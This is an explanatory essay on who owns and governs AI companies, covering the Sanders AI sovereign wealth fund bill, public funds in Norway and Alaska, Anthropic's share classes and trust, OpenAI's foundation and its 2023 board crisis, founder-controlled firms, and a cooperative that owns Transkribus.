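Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas revenues abroad. It is worth about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in most large American technology companies. Norway has fewer than six million people, so each has a notional share of more than $300,000, but nobody can withdraw it. The government may spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year through the national budget.

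Citizens' wishes reach companies through several bodies. Voters elect parliament, which passes the law on the fund and debates its guidelines. The finance ministry writes the detailed mandate. The central bank's investment arm buys and votes the shares, and publishes its votes five days before each company's meeting. The ministry also appoints the members of a Council on Ethics, which investigates companies and recommends which ones the fund should exclude. The central bank's board decides whether to exclude them.

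Parliament can change what the fund owns by giving it a clear instruction. In 2015 all the parties in parliament agreed that the fund should sell its shares in companies that depended heavily on coal, and the central bank excluded a first group of 52 the following spring. But the fund gives up its votes when it sells, so it can no longer use them to change those companies.

In August 2025, Norwegian newspapers reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that serviced fighter jet engines during the war in Gaza. The fund sold several Israeli holdings and, under its ethics rules, excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers the Israeli army used. The US State Department objected. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then warned that the same rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their services to Israel's government. On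 November 4, 2025, parliament voted to suspend new exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules.

Some Norwegians saw this as a betrayal of the fund's principles. In one sense the system worked well, since elected representatives changed the policy openly and voters can punish them for it. But voters wanted both ethical investments and high returns, and parliament had to choose between them. It chose returns when the rules looked likely to affect some of the world's most valuable AI companies.

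### What Alaskans defend

Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. Voters created the fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, and at least a quarter of the state's income from mineral leases and royalties goes into it.

Alaskans defend this payment strongly. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83 per cent said no. Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half. Some legislators sued, but the state's Supreme Court held that the legislature had to approve the payment each year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but he has mostly failed to get the legislature to pay it.

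Residents have no comparable control over the investments. The governor appoints all six trustees, two of whom must come from his cabinet. The trustees and their staff decide what to buy, aiming to earn money safely. In December 2021 the trustees dismissed the fund's chief executive, Angela Rodell, without a public vote, after a year in which the fund had earned nearly 30 per cent. Rodell said she was dismissed for opposing the governor's plans for spending the fund's money, but his office denied this.

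Every Alaskan can compare this year's dividend with last year's. An Alaskan who wanted to know how the trustees had voted on an AI company's safety report would have to search for the answer, and the vote would make no visible difference to her payment.

### What the Sanders bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would give the American public half of every large AI company in the country. It would cover any company with yearly sales of more than $200 million from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline should say "a year" instead of "a month", notes that the bill would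 cover Nvidia, Tesla and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies would pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would create another 100 for the Treasury, halving each existing shareholder's stake. The company would have to issue the shares even if its charter forbade it, and it would owe more whenever it issued new shares to investors or employees.

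The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. If Alphabet's AI business became a separate company with the same shareholders and share classes, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 53 per cent to less than 27 per cent, and the public fund would have 50 per cent.

The other shareholders could not outvote a fund with half the votes, and they could tie with it only if every one of them voted against it. If holders of 80 per cent of the private shares voted, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about 56 per cent. Under the usual rules, that would be enough to win every contested seat on the board. Sanders has described his plan as giving the government equal representation with other owners, but the bill directs the fund to place as many board members as its shares entitle it to, which at many companies could eventually be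 the whole board.

### Who would instruct an AI company

An independent commission of seven people would run the fund and cast its votes. The table lists the steps between a citizen's vote and the model, using the example of a citizen who wants the model to refuse fewer questions about medicines.

| Step | Who acts | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| Propose commissioners | Senate Majority Leader for four seats, Speaker of the House for three | Some seats need particular expertise, for example in AI or privacy |
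| Appoint them | The president, with the Senate's consent | At most four from one party; five-year terms |
| Vote the shares and choose directors | The commission | Promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency |
| Set company policy | The board | The fund's directors must advance the same five goals |
| Change the model | Executives and engineers | Nothing specific |

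The fund's directors could put the five goals ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill also overrides the duty of directors in a public benefit corporation to balance different interests. A director chosen by the fund could therefore push for fewer refusals even if that hurt the company, as long as it served one of the goals.

The goals would not settle the matter, however, since both sides could appeal to public safety. The seven commissioners would have to rely on their own judgement, and citizens could not petition them or vote on the question. The bill does require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, which would help the public judge how it votes on mergers and directors, but few decisions about refusals reach a shareholder vote.

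The commission also could not use its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. If companies compete partly on how freely their models answer, a single rule about doses for both ChatGPT and Claude might break this ban.

### Whether the president could dismiss the commissioners

The bill would let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably covers any commission that exercises executive power, and that the president can now apparently remove the members of dozens of such commissions at will. The court made an exception for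 the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history.

A court might treat Sanders's commission differently, since it would vote shares rather than issue regulations or bring cases. But under the ruling, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A commission that uses half the votes in private companies to pursue goals set by Congress seems to fit that description, and it would have no long history to protect it.

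If so, a president could do to the commission what Trump did to the TVA board. He would still have to pick replacements from the congressional leaders' lists, and the Senate could refuse to confirm them. But commissioners who expected to be dismissed for opposing him might do what he wanted without a direct order. The president would then be the principal in practice, although the bill names the American people as the owners.

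### Paying 5 per cent without selling shares

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promises every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, either on direct payments or on needs such as health care and housing. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

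Alaska also draws about 5 per cent a year, but it can sell investments to raise the money. The bill forbids any payment that would require selling shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the other half of any dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) calculates that this is about ten times the rate at which technology companies usually pay dividends. The companies' value would probably also fall once investors knew that the government would control them.

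Alaska's experience suggests a political problem too. The bill lists the state's recent dividends, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. If Americans came to expect a similar payment from AI companies, they would notice when it shrank. A commissioner who wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons would then have to explain the delay to 340 million people expecting a payment.

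### The case for a public stake

Sanders mainly argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art and conversations, so the public deserves a share of the money and a say. Fewer than a dozen executives now make decisions that could put millions of people out of work. The commission could use its votes to block such decisions.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) likewise see public stakes mainly as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They note that many countries hold shares in important companies, including the carmakers Volkswagen and Renault. They criticise the Trump administration for acquiring stakes in more than two dozen companies with little public debate, but don't think this discredits public stakes.

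The record of public utilities gives them some support. Sacramento's voters closed a reactor, and TVA kept its technology jobs in-house once the president intervened. Public owners with real control over a board can change what an organisation does. A board seat also lets the public's representatives hear about a plan before the company carries it out, whereas regulators may find out only later.

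### The case against it

American Action Forum, which favours free markets, expects the government's directors to pursue political agendas, and other directors to go along with them for fear of retaliation. TVA's history makes this a serious objection. The think tank also worries about one owner having directors at every large AI company. American law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The commission could appoint different people to each board, but they would all have the same instructions. The bill bans coordination, but if two directors with identical goals voted alike, it would be hard to prove that they had coordinated. Index funds already own shares in rival companies, but they don't have half the votes or choose the directors.

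Another objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, called this a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the government also buys from these companies and may have to prosecute them. DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, because their funds invested income from resources the governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders would reply that the public already has a claim on the knowledge AI companies used.

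Some people who share Senator Sanders's aims also dislike his method. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026; Nathan Sanders is not the senator) argues that public ownership would make the government more likely to serve the companies than to restrain them. It proposes taxing the companies and having public institutions build competing models. As evidence, it points out that Norway's fund has not made oil companies greener. That comparison is weak because the fund may not own more than 10 per cent of any company's votes. Equinor, Norway's main oil company, is a better comparison because the state directly owns about two-thirds of its shares. The government could dictate Equinor's climate policy, but it has repeatedly voted with the board against other shareholders' climate proposals. This suggests that a state with control may choose not to use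 it when it depends on the money.

The bill tries to prevent this by ranking its goals above profit. But "financial solvency" is one of the goals, and politicians who rely on the payments would help choose the commissioners. Taxing AI companies would at least keep the government off their boards, but it would not completely remove the conflict, since a government that depends on tax from AI profits also wants those profits to grow.

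### The bill's prospects and the rival proposals

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and no later action. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

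The general idea of a public stake has more support. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to meet Sanders in June and told him he wants the public to own part of AI companies but could not accept 50 per cent. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, with the aim that other AI companies would give similar stakes. Altman said that reports of the offer contained many inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026).

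In June, Trump spoke of making the public "a partner with the companies". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he ruled out nationalising the AI laboratories in an interview published on October 1, but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in that company. Trump's officials differ on what to do with any shares. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to finance the investment accounts the administration has created for children.

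David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposes government ownership. He joked that he could almost support the Sanders plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public by predicting mass unemployment. His serious concern is that a government that controlled AI models could use them to watch people, rewrite history and enforce approved opinions (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He worries about conservatives being the victims, but people of any party could fear the same from their opponents. The danger is greatest if the president can dismiss the commissioners.

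A smaller stake would not necessarily give the public any control. When the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it received a single "golden share" that carries no right to profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI on the Intel terms would bring the public some money but no say in how ChatGPT answers. A golden share might let the president veto a change to the Model Spec, but it would give the public no share of the profits.

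## Listed AI companies and who can redirect their models

Small investors can already own part of an AI company without action by Congress. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the company and some earlier holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of the offering was for retail investors. Each share sold carried one vote, but Anthropic had structured its stock so that those votes would decide very little.

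### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with regulators in October, lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders and staff | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
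| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

According to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of all the stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4 per cent. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. If one of these partners sells its shares to an unrelated investor, the shares normally convert into Class A shares and gain votes.

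Class F goes further than the usual way for founders to keep control, which is to hold shares with ten votes each. Suppose founders own a fraction *x* of a company in ten-vote shares and everybody else has one vote per share. The founders have a majority if

10*x* > 1 − *x*,

which means that *x* must be more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Founders who sell or give away too much stock lose control. Class F has no such limit, because its 50.1 per cent stays the same however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock. They could give away 98 per cent and still have a say in how Class F votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

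Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before this change. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the matter who said the purpose was partly to insulate the leaders from outside shareholders. The company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, but investors deciding whether to buy in November could only accept it or not buy.

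### What Class A holders can decide

If every share votes, Class F shares carry 50.1 per cent of the votes and Class A shares carry 49.9 per cent. The founders can therefore pass or defeat a proposal with their Class F votes, even if every Class A share is voted the other way. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

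The exception is a deadlock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote Class F, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Support for the proposal is then

49.9*a* + 50.1*a* = 100*a* per cent,

so it passes if more than half of the Class A votes favour it.

Deadlocks should be rare at first. With seven founders, four make a majority, so a yes-or-no vote can deadlock only if someone abstains or is absent. If one founder left, the other six could split evenly. If only three remained, any two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the vote.

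The investors who bought at the listing might not decide the result even in a deadlock. In October each co-founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares. Together they held 1.68 billion, roughly one and a half times as many as the offering put on the market. Founders also sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

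Delaware law generally requires a company to get a separate vote of a class of shares before it changes the charter in a way that specifically harms that class. This lets Class A holders block a narrow kind of change, but it does not help a shareholder who wants Anthropic to do something new.

### The trust and its four seats

Class F controls the general vote, which elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this independence should help the trustees balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

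When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise in stages to a majority (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now choose each other by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, but shareholders have no vote on it.

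The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given its members' careers.

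The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, states that the trust can stop them. But according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The charter in force before the listing entitled them to advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to oppose the transfer, or replace them with directors who would.

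If the trustees choose someone for the "designated" seat, one of the trust's four, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board.

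The founders elect three directors and the trust elects three without needing anyone's approval, so the designated director could cast the deciding vote if the two sides disagree. Anthropic's employees could decide who that director is, which might give them more influence over the board than all the company's Class A holders combined.

In October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so its directors made up half of a board of six. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force that month. If the charter adopted at the listing kept that rule, the trustees give up their majority whenever they leave a seat empty.

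### Who can change or end the trust

In the trust's early years, Anthropic said that "failsafe" provisions let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics quickly noticed this weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company had not published the trust's terms or shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

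The charter later gave the trust a stronger position. The version that loops examined in October 2026 had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. However, the agreement that governs the trust was still private, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

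Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. Either way, the Class A holders cannot change the structure alone, because in Delaware the board has to propose any change to the charter, and the trust and the founders elect the whole board between them.

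Anthropic has also planned for Class T passing to another holder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no such duty. This safeguard is limited because courts give directors much freedom to decide what a public benefit requires.

### After the founders leave

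Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic goes public* that this could take five years or thirty.

The Class A holders would then control the general vote, but that vote would still elect only three of the seven directors. Directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms. If the shareholders' three seats came up in different years, replacing all three directors would take three annual meetings. The trust's power to elect a majority does not expire, so the founders' departure would leave control with the trustees rather than public shareholders.

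### One request, from a shareholder upwards

Suppose a woman bought 25 Class A shares in Anthropic at its listing, for about $2,000, and wants the company to change Claude's constitution so that Claude gives adults direct answers about medicine doses higher than the label recommends.

She could try to put a proposal on the ballot. Under the SEC's current rule, a shareholder with $2,000 of stock must hold it for three years before filing, so she would have to wait until late 2029. A friend with $25,000 of stock could file after one year. Anthropic might then exclude the proposal on the grounds that it concerns ordinary business, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

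If the proposal did reach a vote, it would lose without the founders' support, even if Norway's fund, every index fund and every retail holder voted for it. If it passed, it would probably be only advisory.

She could next try to change the board, but she has no vote for the trust's four directors, and Class F outvotes her on the other three. She could write to the trustees, who cannot order a change to the constitution but can choose directors who might favour one. She would have to persuade a majority of them to treat one kind of refusal as a reason to change the board, which is hard to imagine.

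The board could order the change. In practice, staff and executives, including some of the founders, write the constitution. Dario Amodei helps to direct the Class F vote, sits on the board and runs the company. He would not need his powers as a shareholder to propose that the people who write the constitution change it.

A shareholder might have more influence over Claude's answers as a customer. If she built an application on Claude, she could write its standing instructions and perhaps get somewhat franker answers the same day, and buying shares would add almost nothing to that power.

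### Large owners without votes

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $200 billion at the offering price, but Amazon has no general vote. It still has some leverage because it sells Anthropic computing power.

Other partners have similar advantages. Google can make some of its promised funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and about $10 billion of that funding was still to come after the listing. Zinner describes contracts that let suppliers release money only when they have delivered a certain number of chips, or that settle what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

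If Anthropic missed a revenue target because it delayed a model for safety reasons, it might lose funding just when it was earning less. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether those with the authority to pause a release could still use it in that situation. Anthropic estimates that the public offering raised about $117 billion after costs, which should help for a while. But it has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year.

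Owners can also lack voting power because a company in between holds non-voting shares, such as Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic. A saver whose index fund holds Amazon indirectly owns a little of Anthropic. But even if every Amazon shareholder and Amazon's board wanted Claude to refuse less, Amazon couldn't vote for that change.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the foundation controls. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 per cent but could not elect a director. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

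The foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. However, the foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise it. In 2025 they used that role to obtain written commitments before letting the restructuring proceed.

Under one of these commitments, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee could hold back a model whose answers about medicines it considered reckless, but OpenAI's staff would choose how the model should answer instead, by rewriting the Model Spec.

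The foundation may not be very independent of the business, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are meant to make it more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

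OpenAI may also list its shares. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially with regulators but had not decided when to list, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If OpenAI's foundation keeps its power to choose the directors, public shareholders will have even less formal influence over the board than those in Anthropic, who decide three seats when the founders deadlock.

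### Companies with controlling founders

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Elon Musk holds most of its votes and is its chief executive, so he both chooses the board and can instruct the people who run Grok.

In July 2025, when xAI was still a separate private company, Musk showed how quickly a controlling founder can redirect a model. *The New York Times* reported that Grok had called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised on X for an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates. The earlier changes to Grok's instructions that xAI blamed on employees were unauthorised, but Musk, who had the most authority to approve changes, approved this one.

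Mark Zuckerberg has a similar position at Meta. He has 61 per cent of the votes but, if he holds all the ten-vote stock, only about 13.5 per cent of the shares. He is also chief executive.

Alphabet's two founders together have about 53 per cent of its votes, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the result by siding with one of them. Unlike Anthropic, Alphabet does not need a special rule to give ordinary shareholders a say when its founders are deadlocked.

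Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder. Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon, and each ordinary share in either company has one vote. Each company's shareholders could replace its whole board at one annual meeting, although they have never come close to doing so.

| Company and models | Economic owners | Who elects the board | Who can change the model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Public and earlier investors, founders, staff; Amazon and Google without votes | The trust, four of seven; the founders' company, three | Executives and staff, under the board |
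| OpenAI (GPT) | Foundation 26%, Microsoft, other investors and staff | The foundation | Executives and staff; the foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Musk, other investors and the public | Musk | Musk, as chief executive |
| Meta (its own models) | Mostly funds and the public; Zuckerberg about 13.5% | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, as chief executive |
| Alphabet (Gemini) | Mostly funds and the public | The two founders, if they agree | Executives and staff, under the board |
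| Microsoft and Amazon (their own models) | Mostly funds and the public | All shareholders, one vote per share | Executives and staff, under the board |

The companies differ far more in who elects the board than in who writes the rules for their models. Dispersed owners do not approve the behaviour document at any of them. Only at Microsoft and Amazon could those owners elect a board to change it without the agreement of a founder, trust or foundation.

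### The case for keeping owners at a distance

People who favour insulating an AI company from its shareholders worry that the shareholders would press for profit at the expense of safety. Even if most shareholders are decent people, a bidder might buy the company to drop its safety precautions, an example of what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. Nobody can take over Anthropic this way, because the founders and the trust do not have to sell.

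In a letter to investors that Vonk summarises, the founders describe some decisions they want to protect. They promise to keep Claude free of advertising, because advertising would create pressure to maximise the time people spend on it. They also keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if they lose business. Their example is a model that Anthropic held back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

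Insulation doesn't necessarily hurt investors' returns either. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the higher returns, since investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well.

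The argument is weaker on where the pressure comes from. Shareholders at the large technology companies have mostly voted with the board on AI, so there is little sign that owners are using their votes to demand recklessness. The pressure seems more likely to come from a company's need for money and for staff whose pay depends on the share price. Class F does not address either need. The founders also have a financial interest. At $83 each, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gave away 80 per cent would still have about $4 billion. Of the people at the top of Anthropic's structure, only the trustees are meant to have no such interest.

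### The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI had already tried a board that investors could not vote out. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled the company, chose its own members and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat or vote on the board.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave few details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The dismissal had also put at risk a planned sale in which many of them would sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that he would come back, and three of the four directors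 who had removed him left the board.

Supporters of insulation can point out that OpenAI's directors, who held no shares in the company, lost to people who had money at stake. If the directors had dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model, investors and employees could have reversed the dismissal in the same way. On this view, directors who protect a mission need more protection themselves than OpenAI's had.

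But another special share would not have helped OpenAI's directors, who already had as much protection from shareholders' votes as the law could give them. They lost because the employees could leave for Microsoft. In Hart and Moore's terms, the board could not exclude the staff from the assets they needed, because Microsoft had computers and extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology.

Opponents of insulation can cite the same events. A few directors made a decision that affected hundreds of employees and millions of users, barely explained it, and answered to no one who could review it. An independent review concluded in March 2024 that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So directors whom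 nobody could vote out had used their power for a reason other than safety, the usual justification for giving it to them.

The people who forced them out were a poor substitute for an electorate. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft could threaten the company because the employees had scarce skills and Microsoft had a great deal of computing power. The public, whom the nonprofit existed to benefit, had no part in the outcome.

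If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not use Class F to bring him back, since it elects only three directors. The staff could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The founders' side could also wait until the trust tried to fill or vacate the designated seat, then ask the nominating committee to send the matter to employees. Class E gives Anthropic's staff a limited legal form of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised. This may make a crisis more orderly, but it would also give people who own Anthropic stock a vote on who guards the company against its financial interests.

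### The case against guardians whom nobody can remove

When Anthropic's structure is fully staffed, seven founders and five trustees choose the whole board. Vonk notes that the structure deliberately replaces shareholders' supervision with theirs, which leaves governments as the main outside check. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

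The founders and trustees can check each other to some extent. The trust can elect directors who would replace the chief executive, and the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust. But both groups could be wrong together, particularly since the founders chose the people who began the trust's chain of appointments. They might share a view of what benefits humanity that most users and shareholders reject. Having no financial stake removes one motive for the trustees to decide badly, but it doesn't give them a reason to listen to anyone.

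Microsoft's shareholders could remove its directors. This power has some value even if shareholders never use it, because the directors know that an activist could gather votes against them after a serious failure. Anthropic's founders and trustees face no comparable risk from the public.

Many institutional investors therefore want founders' extra votes to expire on a fixed date, often seven years after a listing. Class F instead expires based on how many founders remain, which fits Anthropic's argument that these founders are good stewards of its mission. This is a poor safeguard if that argument turns out to be wrong, because the founders who most want to keep control are the least likely to leave.

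## AI owned by cooperatives, public institutions and token holders

A few AI systems belong to cooperatives, public institutions or holders of digital tokens instead of ordinary shareholders. It is easy to find out who owns them, but much harder to find a case in which the owners decided how a model should behave.

### A cooperative for reading old handwriting

Transkribus is an AI service that turns images of historical documents into searchable text. It belongs to READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria. Two universities, a university company and one individual founded the cooperative in 2019. The British Library and the University of Cambridge were among the early members, and the cooperative now has more than 250 co-owners, according to READ-COOP's *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus*.

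Under READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022), a person who buys a €250 share has one vote. An institution must buy at least four shares and gets one vote for every four, up to five votes, which cost €5,000. Members who invest but cannot use the service may together hold at most a quarter of all votes. The cooperative does not distribute profits, as READ-COOP's *Join us, become part of the revolution of handwritten text recognition* explains, so members mainly gain a better service, a discount and a say in its decisions.

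These rules avoid some problems that members of American electric cooperatives have faced. Any member can nominate a director until a few days before the general meeting. Nobody may cast proxies for more than one member, so the board cannot win elections with thousands of blank forms, as Rappahannock's did. A single vote is also more likely to decide the result in a small cooperative. If members had one vote each and were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time with 250 members and 0.4 per cent with 40,000.

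At READ-COOP, the members' general meeting decides the principles of business policy and strategy, and the board must pursue them. If the invented cooperative with the AI assistant had this rule, its members might be able to adopt the principle that adults should get straight answers about medicines, though the board would still have to interpret it.

It is unclear whether READ-COOP's members have ever voted on how a model should behave. The cooperative tells them they vote on "strategy and policies". The statutes record only one decision of the general meeting, a unanimous one in May 2021 to correct a founding member's name. Members have a right to read the minutes of their meetings, but the statutes don't give outsiders that right.

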